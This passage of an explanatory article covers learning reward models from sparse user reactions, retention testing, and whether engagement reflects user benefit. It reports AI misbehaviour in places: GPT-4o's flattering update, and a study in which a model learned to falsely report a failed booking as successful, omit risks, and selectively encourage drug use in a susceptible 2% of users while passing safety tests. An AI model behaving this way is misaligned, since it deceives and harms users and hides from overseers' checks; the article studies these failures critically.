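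The raw log makes the letter look ten times as popular, and the division restores the tie. To use this in training, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, give each example the loss

$$L = \frac{Y}{q}\,\ell_1 + \left(1 - \frac{Y}{q}\right)\ell_0$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the user reacted and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the chance that a user who likes the response reacts. The model's loss is $\ell_1$ if the user liked the response and $\ell_0$ if not. When $q$ is 1/20, a copied joke counts 20 times as a like and −19 times as a dislike. The negative weight makes up for the 19 other liked jokes that nobody copied, which the formula counts as dislikes.

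This correction adds noise. With 1,000 users, the estimate that 60% like the letter has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, but for the joke the standard error is 10.8 points. Hearts would be far noisier, because if users liked 60% of responses and gave hearts to 0.1%, each heart would have to represent 600 liked responses.

Saito and colleagues reduce the noise by clipping $q$, which means setting a minimum for it. A minimum of 10% halves the standard error of the joke's estimated popularity to 5.4 points, but it also halves the estimate itself to 30%. Developers have to choose the minimum by testing how well the resulting model predicts new data.

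### Estimating who would have reacted

The division works only if developers know $q$. In March 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, proposed a way to estimate it together with users' preferences. Their method, ImplicitRM, has four variables. $X$ is a message and its response, $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the response, $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to act, and $Y$ is the recorded reaction:

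$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

The log contains only $X$ and $Y$, so a missing reaction has three possible explanations:

| Does the user like it? ($Y^*$) | Inclined to act? ($T$) | Reaction in the log ($Y$) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 0 |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates $p$, the chance that the user likes the response, and the other estimates $q$, the chance that the user is inclined to act. If there was no reaction, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user liked the response anyway:

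$$w = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

If there was a reaction, $w$ is 1. The preference network then trains with binary cross-entropy, using $w$ as the label, and a similar loss trains the network for $q$. The method alternates between estimating $w$ and updating the two networks. With the correct values for the joke, $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.05$, each of the 970 users who didn't copy it has a 58.8% chance of having liked it. That adds 570 likes to the 30 copies, for a total of 600 again. For the letter, the 700 users who didn't copy it add 300 likes to the 300 copies, so the joke and the letter tie again without any weights of 20 or −19.

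### Results and assumptions

Wang and colleagues tested the method on reactions they simulated from the known ratings in three public datasets. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no reaction as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best earlier method for each dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
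| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Nearly all the methods that allowed for unrecorded likes did much better than the baseline of treating silence as dislike, and the choice among the best of them mattered less. The advantage was largest when reactions were scarce. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the baseline was about 0.65 when 10% of liked responses got a reaction, and 0.10 when 90% did. Hearts on Meta's assistant are far scarcer than the reactions in this test. Even if users liked only half of all responses, just 0.2% of the liked ones would have a heart.

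The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. On the HarmBench safety test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.838 when trained with the reward model that treated silence as dislike and 0.926 when trained with ImplicitRM. They did not test helpfulness or engagement in this way.

The simulation leaves out the problem in the example of the letter and the joke, which is that people react to some kinds of good response less often than others. The simulated chance of a reaction depended only on whether the response was good, plus a random adjustment that set how many good responses got a reaction. Good factual answers and good casual replies were therefore equally likely to get one. ImplicitRM beat the other methods in this test, but the test cannot show that it corrects for responses that people like but seldom react to.

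The method also assumes that people never react to responses they dislike, which rules out misclicks and sarcastic hearts, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof that the method is unbiased also requires the estimated probabilities in the table of explanations to be correct. Reaction data alone can't guarantee this, because the log determines only the product $pq$. A copy rate of 3% could mean that 60% of users like a joke and 5% of those copy it, or that 5% like it and 60% of those copy it. Swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves ImplicitRM's formulas unchanged, so something other than the reactions has to determine which network has learned preference.

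### What else developers need to know

In *Identifiability Matters*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out when click data can separate an item's quality from the chance that a user notices it. They assume that the chance of a click is the product of the two, and that the chance of noticing depends only on circumstances, such as the item's position on the page. Under these assumptions, relative quality can be recovered if and only if items shown in more than one circumstance connect all the circumstances.

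Suppose a chatbot's users copy the same letter 30% of the time on computers and 6% of the time on phones. Copying must be five times as likely on computers. If a recipe appears only on phones and users also copy it 6% of the time, they like it as much as the letter. If the letter had appeared only on computers, developers couldn't compare copying rates across the two devices, and the recipe could be better or worse. Developers can make the comparison possible by showing some responses on both devices, or they can assume that two similar circumstances have the same effect and accept some error.

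This doesn't solve the problem of the joke, because users rarely copy it wherever it appears, even when they enjoy it. To learn how many people enjoyed it, developers need some direct judgments from users or annotators.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, published in October by a team that overlaps with ImplicitRM's, therefore add a small set of reliable labels. They estimate two error rates for each response, the chance $\mu$ that the log records a like as a dislike and the chance $\nu$ of the reverse. The corrected label is

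$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

where $r$ is the label in the log. If nobody reacts to responses they dislike, $\nu$ is 0 and $\mu$ is $1-q$, so the formula becomes $r/q$, the same division that restored the tie. The method adjusts the error rates until the corrected labels resemble the reliable ones for similar conversations.

Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of the training data as reliable labels and added simulated errors to the rest. On HelpSteer, $R^2$ was −0.187 without correction, worse than always guessing the average. Correcting with a single error rate for all responses raised it to 0.100, and using separate rates raised it to 0.343. The gains on the other two datasets were smaller. For a training set of a million conversations, like the one for Meta's heart model, 5% would be 50,000 judgments. These would also be less reliable than the experiment's labels, which were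 correct by definition, because annotators disagree about which of two responses is more engaging.

Developers can more easily estimate how likely a user is to react if users can leave bad ratings as well as good ones. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) notes that with star ratings, the log shows who chose to give one. A thumbs down likewise shows that the user was willing to react, whereas a missing heart doesn't show whether they were.

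People who react may also have different tastes from those who don't. Suppose half of all users are enthusiasts who like 80% of a character's jokes and react to 20% of those they like. The rest like 40% and react to 2% of those. Overall, users like 60% of the jokes and react to 8.4%. Dividing 8.4% by the two groups' average reaction rate for liked jokes, 11%, gives an estimate of 76%, which is too high because most of the reactions come from enthusiasts. Correcting each group separately gives the right figure, 60%, but no weighting can recover the tastes of people who never react. ImplicitRM's two networks take only the conversation as input, so developers would have to add information about each user's habits to make this correction.

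### Weights, constraints and ranking

Even a corrected signal measures only part of what makes a response good, so developers have to combine it with other scores. Suppose the chatbot has drafted three replies to the tenant who wants her deposit back. Both scores below are on a common scale.

| Reply | Annotator-preference score | User-signal score |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, correct letter | 2.0 | 0.2 |
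| The same letter with a friendly opening | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Praise for her courage and a letter that cites an invented law | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The simplest method is a weighted sum, which Han and colleagues used for hearts. With weights of 0.7 for preference and 0.3 for the user signal, the friendly letter scores 1.53 and the invented law 1.18. But if reinforcement learning leads to more flattering praise that raises the invented law's user-signal score above about 4.2, the invented law will score higher overall. Developers can test the weights on current responses, but training may produce responses for which those weights no longer work.

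Using a constraint, as Han and colleagues suggested for hearts, removes this trade-off. If a reply needs a preference score of at least 1.5, the one with the invented law is excluded, and the friendly letter is chosen because it has the higher user-signal score of the remaining two. But a constraint ignores differences in quality above the minimum. A reply that scores 1.5 on preference and 1.0 on the user signal would be chosen over one that scores 3.0 and 0.9, although the second is probably much better.

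Developers can use either of these formulas to rank finished responses. Because they choose from a fixed set of drafts, the chatbot doesn't keep searching for ever more flattering praise. They can also replace the scores with ranks, so that the most flattering reply comes first on the user signal whether it scores 3 or 30. If they double each reply's preference rank and add its user signal rank, the plain letter gets 5 points, the friendly one 6 and the invented law 7, and the lowest total wins. However, ranks hide how close the scores were. Annotators barely distinguish the plain letter from the friendly one, yet the friendly one ranks a full place lower on preference.

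Ranking is the most cautious choice for a signal whose biases developers don't yet understand. It also suits scores corrected for missing reactions, because dividing by a small probability produces extreme values that can dominate a weighted sum. Combining ranking with a constraint would be safer still. Developers would first discard drafts that fail on preference or safety, then use the user signal to choose among the rest. If several versions trained this way do well in live tests, the case for giving the signal a small weight in reinforcement learning is stronger.

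## Testing a new model on retention

Return visits are too noisy to score single responses, but they can show whether one version of a chatbot keeps more users than another. Developers randomly assign users to the old or the new version, keep each user on the same version throughout the test, and compare how many in each group come back. They can run this test whether they trained the new version on annotators' choices, hearts or anything else.

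Without random assignment, the comparison can be badly misleading. *Sports Agent* (2026) compared people who used an improved sports chatbot in October with people who used the old one in July. The share who came back exactly a week after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October. The new version may well be better, but different sports are in season in those two months, which could also have affected how many people returned. Tribbia points out in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) that a new model also tends to arrive with advertising and press coverage, which can raise use regardless of the model's quality.

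### Four measures of use

When Meta tested its AI characters, it measured breadth (the share of days active) and depth (the activity per active user). Depth can rise when light users leave, even if nobody uses the chatbot more. The table shows what five hypothetical people would do in a week with each version.

| User | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 days, 60 messages | 6 days, 60 messages |
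| Ben | 5 days, 40 messages | 5 days, 40 messages |
| Carla | 1 day, 2 messages | 1 day, 2 messages |
| Dev | 1 day, 4 messages | Left |
| Ella | 1 day, 4 messages | Left |
| Share of days active | 14 of 35 (40%) | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| Messages per active user | 110 / 5 = 22 | 102 / 3 = 34 |

Two of the five users left because of the new version, and messages per active user rose by 55%. Averaged over all five users, messages per person fell from 22 to 20.4.

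Sessions per user counts separate visits, so it distinguishes someone who opens the chatbot four times a day from someone who opens it once. Developers have to decide when a session ends. Microsoft's search engine Bing starts a new one after 30 minutes without activity.

Day-30 retention is simple, but it can miss people who return regularly. Someone who starts on a Monday and returns every Monday is active on days 7, 14, 21 and 28, yet counts as lost on day 30. A window from day 24 to day 30 would include that person.

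OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Unlike total messages and time spent, return visits can at least be compatible with short conversations.

### How worse results raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug made Bing show very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked good compared with the results. Bing's executives had set query share and revenue per search as long-term goals, so a team that judged the experiment by the closest short-term measures, queries and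 revenue per user, would have kept the bug.

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

An A/B test fixes the number of users by design. Queries per session should usually fall as results improve, but they also fall when people give up. The researchers therefore preferred to measure sessions per user, since satisfied people should come back more often. Suppose a fault raises queries per session by 15% and lowers sessions per user by 4%. Queries per user then rise by 10.4% (1.15 × 0.96 = 1.104), and only the drop in sessions per user indicates a problem.

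The paper gives no figure for sessions per user in the experiment with the bug, but a later experiment supports the choice of that metric. Sigerson and colleagues recount that Bing deliberately made its results less relevant and found that people put more effort into refining their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

The same split works for chatbots, with messages in place of queries. Sessions per user is again the better measure, though an imperfect one, because people also come back to complain.

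### Planning the test

Suppose 10% of new users are active on day 30, and the developers want to detect a relative gain of 3%, to 10.3%. By the sample-size rule, each group needs

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.003^2} = 160{,}000$$

users. Meta typically gives each version in a test 10% of its traffic. A chatbot that gained 40,000 new users a day and did the same would take 40 days to fill the groups, and the last people to join would need another 30 days to reach day 30. The whole test would take ten weeks. Chai's groups of at least 10,000 users were far cheaper, but at this base rate, groups of 10,000 could reliably detect only gains of about 12% or more.

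Many real improvements are much smaller than 3%. *SERM* (2026) reports that a new model for judging the relevance of search results cut negative feedback by 1.2% but raised 14-day retention by only 0.0359%. If that gain is relative and half of users came back, detecting it reliably would take about 124 million users per group. A retention test that finds no effect may therefore have been too small to detect one.

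Since developers can run few such tests, they have to choose which versions to include. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tried to predict the results of Meta's seven-day engagement tests. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours, then used it to score each version's answers to 4,832 fixed prompts. In two batches of later tests, when the two models being compared belonged to different tiers of capability, 53 of the classifier's 54 confident predictions were in the wrong direction.

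A combined score that also used the models' tiers did much better. In the second batch, 58 of its 75 confident predictions matched the live result and none reversed it. For models in the same tier, though, it got 25 of 42 predictions right, hardly better than the classifier's 23 of 40. Li and colleagues recommend using the combined score to choose candidates, but keep randomised tests as the evidence for a launch.

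### What distorts the result

When a chatbot changes, regular users may use it more than usual for a few days and then lose interest. This novelty effect makes the new version look better than it is. Developers can remove the effect by ignoring data from the first week or by counting only new users, for whom both versions are equally new.

However, according to Kohavi and colleagues, most apparent novelty effects are due to chance. In a three-week test of a change that does nothing, the first day's difference has a 67% chance of falling outside the final margin of error. As more users join, the difference shrinks towards zero, which looks like a trend. If the new model does badly on the first day by chance, developers who hope for a good result can easily mistake this drift for users warming to it.

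Users' habits from the old model can hide a real improvement in the new one. A tenant who pasted her address into every message because the old version kept forgetting it may keep doing so for weeks. Old conversations can also pass the old model's style on to the new one, as they did with Meta's emojis.

Users' habits can carry over from one experiment to the next. Bing used to assign the same groups of users to successive tests. After one 47-day experiment ended, its effect on sessions per user took about three weeks to fade. In another case, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and their use had not fully recovered after three months. Anyone who tested a new model on that group would have blamed the model for the lower use. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend randomly reassigning users for every test and checking that the groups behaved alike beforehand.

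Some people have more than one account. Suppose a fifth of users have one for work and one for home, and the developers assign each account to a version separately. Half of those people, a tenth of all users, will see both versions, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller. Someone who abandons one account for the other also looks like a lost user. Where the law and the sign-up process allow it, assigning people instead of accounts avoids both problems.

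Rival chatbots are harder to account for. If a competitor launches a better model during the test, both groups lose users, so the comparison stays fair, but the measured effect may not hold once the market changes again. The logs also don't show whether a tenant stopped using the chatbot because she switched to a rival or because she got her deposit back.

Changes in logging can produce false gains. Bing once added code that slightly slowed the page after a click, and recorded clicks rose because the delay gave some browsers time to report clicks they had been failing to report before leaving the page. Similarly, if a software change makes a chatbot reconnect more often, the chatbot could appear to have more sessions.

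If a test enrols people as they turn up, stopping after a week also leaves out most occasional users, such as tenants who sometimes have a legal problem. In a week, the test will include nearly all daily users but only about a quarter of those who come once a month. A week is still the minimum, because people behave differently on weekdays and at weekends.

Effects on return visits also grow slowly. The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop said that on social media, a ranking change takes around a month to reach half of its full effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a test shows only 15% of it after a week and 88% after three months.

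A short test can still get the direction right. Researchers at Netflix examined 200 A/B tests and found that in 95% of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. A longer test isn't always more precise. At Bing, the margin of error for sessions per user hardly shrank over a month, because differences between heavy and light users grew and cancelled out the benefit of having more users. Developers need more users per day to get a more precise figure, and a longer test to see delayed effects.

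### Long-running comparison groups

A company can catch delayed effects by keeping a small random group of users on the old version for months or years. Facebook has a group that receives none of the changes it tests. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that this lets Facebook measure the combined effect of many experiments over a longer period.

In another group of Facebook users, the effect of a change reversed over time. The company gave this group, chosen at random, a feed with fewer of its usual quality filters. The filters that mattered most were those against clickbait and against websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts and other items, so a one-month test would have favoured removing the filters. After two years, they were less active than everyone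 else.

The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' paper considered such reversals rare, but named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. Training a chatbot to get replies is a change of that kind, and hooks that keep people talking are much like clickbait. The evidence that short tests usually get the direction of an effect right may therefore be least reliable for the methods that most need testing.

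Google developed a way to separate what users have learned from how they react to the current version. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe studies in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* in which one of two groups typically saw a changed selection of search ads for about three months. Both groups then saw the same ads. Any remaining difference between them had to come from earlier experience, such as learning to ignore ads ("ads blindness").

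They also found a way to track this learning as it happened. Each day, Google picked a new group of people, who saw the changed ads for that day only. Comparing each day's group with the long-term group showed how several weeks of exposure had affected people's willingness to click.

This work led Google to cut ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business. They reject the idea that more ads mean more money, although short tests might support it. They don't give short-term and long-term revenue figures to compare, so Facebook's case is better evidence that a short-term effect can reverse over the long term.

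Chatbot developers could borrow the method by giving one group a more flattering version for three months, then moving everyone to the same model. If the first group then came back less often than the other users, the flattery had probably reduced their trust in the chatbot.

Keeping people on an old model is expensive, and Tribbia notes that many companies are unwilling to do it. Tribbia instead suggests comparing users of the new version by the tasks they did before its release. If the new model is much better at code but only slightly better at fiction, programmers should increase their use more than novelists. On synthetic data with a known effect, the method recovered 81% to 88% of that effect before correcting for measurement error. The method would fail if programmers' use was already growing faster for some other reason, so it is a fallback for companies that have no comparison group.

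### A release checklist

Retention is too insensitive to replace direct tests of quality. Suppose a new version gives 3% of newcomers a false answer to an important question, up from 2%, and a false answer drives away half of the people who would otherwise have stayed. If day-30 retention is about 10%, the extra errors lower it by 0.05 percentage points, and detecting that drop would take almost 6 million users per group. Checking about 3,900 answers from each version would reveal the rise in errors.

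The direct tests should also come before the retention test, because nobody should have to use an unsafe version for a month just so developers can measure retention. A new version should then pass every check separately.

| Check | How to carry it out | What retention could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Score answers to questions with known answers, including some like those users ask | A tenant returns because she believes in an invented law |
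| Safety | Run automatic tests and have people try to provoke harmful answers | A forged receipt pleases the user who asked for it |
| Needless refusals | Count refusals of harmless requests | Regular users rephrase the request and stay |
| Blind quality ratings | Have annotators compare both versions without knowing which is which, and continue each conversation with a randomly chosen response, as Meta does | People keep coming back out of habit although the answers are worse |
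| Finished tasks | Have judges read a sample of completed conversations | A tenant gets her deposit back and has no reason to return |
| Style | Track farewells, emojis, questions and length | Small changes add up over several versions |
| Retention | Compare new users' day-30 retention, and everyone's share of days active and sessions per user, in a randomised test whose size and length the developers fixed beforehand | – |
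| Delayed effects | Keep a small group on the old version after release | Early gains turn into losses after the test ends |

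## Whether returning users are better off

A retention test can show that a new version of a chatbot keeps more users, but not that those users are better off. In tests of ChatGPT's April 2025 update, people were more likely to come back daily to the new version, according to OpenAI employees. The company withdrew the update within days of releasing it because it flattered users. People also abandon tools that disappoint them, so return visits are some evidence of benefit. How strong that evidence is depends on whether people come back by choice or on impulse, and on whether they discover the chatbot's mistakes.

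### One more message than the user wanted

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

They model each user as two decision-makers. A considered self decides whether to visit and judges what the visit is worth. An impulsive self reacts only to the latest item, and if the item appeals to it, the user carries on without thinking about leaving. The researchers had posts and videos in mind, but an item could equally be one exchange with a chatbot. The model uses four numbers:

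- $v$ is the average value of an exchange while the user still benefits from the conversation.
- $W$ is the value of what the user would otherwise do with the time.
- $q$ is the chance, after each exchange, that the user would benefit from another.
- $p$ is the chance that an exchange hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call moreishness.

A visit contains on average $1/(1-q)$ useful exchanges, each with a net value of $v-W$. The impulsive self then adds $p/(1-p)$ more, which bring no benefit and cost $W$ each. The expected length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are therefore

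$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the considered self stays away and both are zero.

Suppose the tenant's values are $v=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.5$, so she needs two exchanges on average. The developer then trains her chatbot to end answers with teasers, which raises $p$ and changes nothing else.

| Chance that an exchange hooks her | Exchanges per visit | Net benefit per visit |
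|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A developer who saw only the length of a user's visits would keep adding teasers until the visits were worthless to her, and would not understand why she then quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if only moreishness changes (how strongly the content makes users want to continue), engagement peaks exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero.

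Visits can also get longer because the chatbot has improved. If it became useful for more of her problems, raising $q$ to 0.8 without any teasers, she would again average five exchanges, but her net benefit would be 10 instead of 1.

A chatbot can also waste her time without appealing to her impulsive self. Suppose it spreads each answer over more messages, which lowers $v$ to 1.8 and raises $q$ to 0.75. Her visits double in length to four exchanges, and her benefit falls from 4 to 3.2. The researchers give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

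### How much return visits add

In this model, a user's considered self decides whether to visit, so the number of visitors should be a better measure of benefit than the length of their visits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms track both, because longer sessions from fewer people are a warning sign of moreish content.

But the warning can come late. Suppose $v=3$ and $q=0.5$ still, but users have different things to do with their time, so $W$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2.

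| Chance of a hook | Exchanges per visit | Share of users who visit | Average net benefit over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 20% | 0.1 |

Any retention test would detect the fall to 20%. But when the chance of a hook rises from 0 to 0.5, visits become 50% longer, everybody still comes, and the average benefit halves. People keep coming as long as the chatbot is better than their next-best option, so their visits are weak evidence of how much better it is.

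The model also favours return visits as a signal because it assumes that users can estimate what a visit will be worth to them, and it leaves out habit. Agarwal and colleagues, in their work on the timing of visits, instead assumed that a session could bring someone back on impulse. If people open a chatbot the way they reach for another crisp, impulse drives their return visits as well as their behaviour during a visit. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a related problem with videos that friends share on other sites, since people start watching without having decided to visit the platform. A notification from a chatbot could have the same effect.

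### The case for trusting return visits

A tenant who uses a chatbot to write a letter to her landlord rates the letter before he answers it, but she may have his reply by the time she decides whether to use the chatbot again. Training on return visits could therefore filter out flattery that training on a single rating would reward.

Evidence from other products supports this. Bing's users gradually came back less often when its results got worse, and the Facebook users who saw more clickbait were less active after two years. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong similarly told the New York Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

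But the filter works only on harm that users discover and blame on the chatbot. If the chatbot tells the tenant that her case is unbeatable and she loses, she may blame the judge. Someone who hears that his novel is brilliant may never show it to anyone else, and so never learn whether the praise was accurate. Next-day return also misses harm that users discover later, since most landlords take more than a day to answer a letter.

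### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two explanations of what went wrong with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little thought about how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the details.

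OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Han and colleagues had seen something similar on a smaller scale, when giving more weight to hearts taught Meta's assistant to say goodbye too early.

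The company's checks before release gave conflicting results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None among the release checks |

OpenAI sided with the users in the A/B test and later said this was "the wrong call". It began releasing the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

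The experts' doubts were vague, but they had noticed a fault that OpenAI's measurements didn't cover. OpenAI had no metric for sycophancy, so good results on its other metrics were not evidence against the experts' impression. However, a company that blocked every release over a vague doubt would release very little.

### Whether flattery brought people back

OpenAI's second explanation lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but gives no return rate for the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported more detail after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, one of these, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.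 The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

If the four employees are right, the reward came from reactions, and daily returns then failed to reveal the problem and even helped justify the release. That would be strong evidence against using next-day return as a safeguard.

The test result is much weaker evidence about retention over a month or more. The report gives neither the size of the increase nor the length of the test, and people in a short test have little time to tire of flattery or suffer from bad advice. Once everyone had HH, OpenAI's most vocal users hated it immediately, but they may not have been typical, and users who complain don't necessarily leave. OpenAI withdrew HH too quickly for anyone to learn whether users would have gradually left.

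People had more time to be put off by earlier versions of GPT-4o. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and how OpenAI trained the model partly on their choices. OpenAI called this "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions with a lot of this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but daily use rose by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

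Nobody has published the size of that increase. GPT-4o could also handle speech and images, which may have attracted people regardless of how OpenAI trained it. If the training did contribute, people were coming back for something other than better answers to hard questions. Schechner and colleagues also report that some employees had warned overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

Some people who came back for weeks fared badly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in which nine people went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, and OpenAI says it is unclear whether those affected would have become ill anyway. But a company can't assume that returning users are better off, because someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day while losing touch with reality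 also counts as retained.

Other users returned by deliberate choice. When OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 the default in August 2025, so many users complained about its colder tone that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) reported in February, shortly before GPT-4o's final retirement, that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, which it put at about 100,000 people, still used the model every day and that its fans were protesting again. These users could easily have switched to a newer model and had known the old one for a long time. They may be right that it was good for them. Either way, months of experience had not put them off a model with a reputation for flattery, so measuring their retention over a longer period would not have counted against it.

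### When a few users are easy to manipulate

Williams and colleagues examined what happens when only some users reward bad behaviour. Their experiments concern reactions, because simulated users gave the model something like a thumb up or down after one or two exchanges. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. Let the current model talk to thousands of simulated users.
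2. Keep the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.
3. Train the model to make the well-rated responses more likely and the badly rated ones less likely, then start again.

In one setting, users asked the model to book travel, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were considering doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the model learned to leave out the risks. These ratings came after the users had acted but before the harm appeared. Return visits have the same weakness when users come back before the harm appears.

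The most worrying result came from therapy-like conversations. The researchers set up only 2% of the users to reward the model for encouraging things like drug use or violence, and the other 98% to reward sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background and encouraged such behaviour in them, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

Ordinary safety measures did not reliably stop this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted the 2%. Adding conventional safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying and began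 to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Training on return visits would probably affect those two tricks differently. A traveller who believes in a booking that doesn't exist will find out at the airport and may never use the chatbot again, while one who was nudged to stay at home because of the weather won't make any such discovery. Training on returns might therefore discourage the lie but not the nudge, though Williams and colleagues did not test this. When they trained over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no more harm than the short version. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for learning from distant rewards improve.

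The experiment used simulated users, which limits what it can show about real ones. The researchers wrote backgrounds that made susceptible users sound gullible, and real people seldom describe themselves that way. But targeting also occurred when the backgrounds described no one as gullible, and a company's logs contain far more information about each user than a short invented profile.

A small susceptible group can also distort a retention test. Suppose that a new version raises the daily return rate of a susceptible 2% from 50% to 80%, and lowers everyone else's by half a percentage point because they find it irritating. The overall change is

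$$0.02 \times 30 - 0.98 \times 0.5 = +0.11 \text{ percentage points}$$

so a large enough test would favour a version that served both groups worse. Real groups may be smaller still. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. A developer who wants to know how such people are doing has to examine them separately, and users whose time in the chatbot has risen sharply would be a sensible place to start.

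### Heavy use and loneliness

One randomised trial on chatbots and dependence measured time spent, which is related to return visits but isn't the same. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days and were told to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

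People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The analysis adjusted for people's starting scores. The link with dependence was the strongest, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale.

However, the researchers did not assign people to long or short conversations. A bad week could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot, and adjusting for starting scores can't correct for that. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, MIT Media Lab's joint summary of this trial and a larger study of ChatGPT's logs, describes the link with extended use as a correlation and "not causal". The trial also can't show who would have chosen to come back, because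 everyone had to use the chatbot daily.

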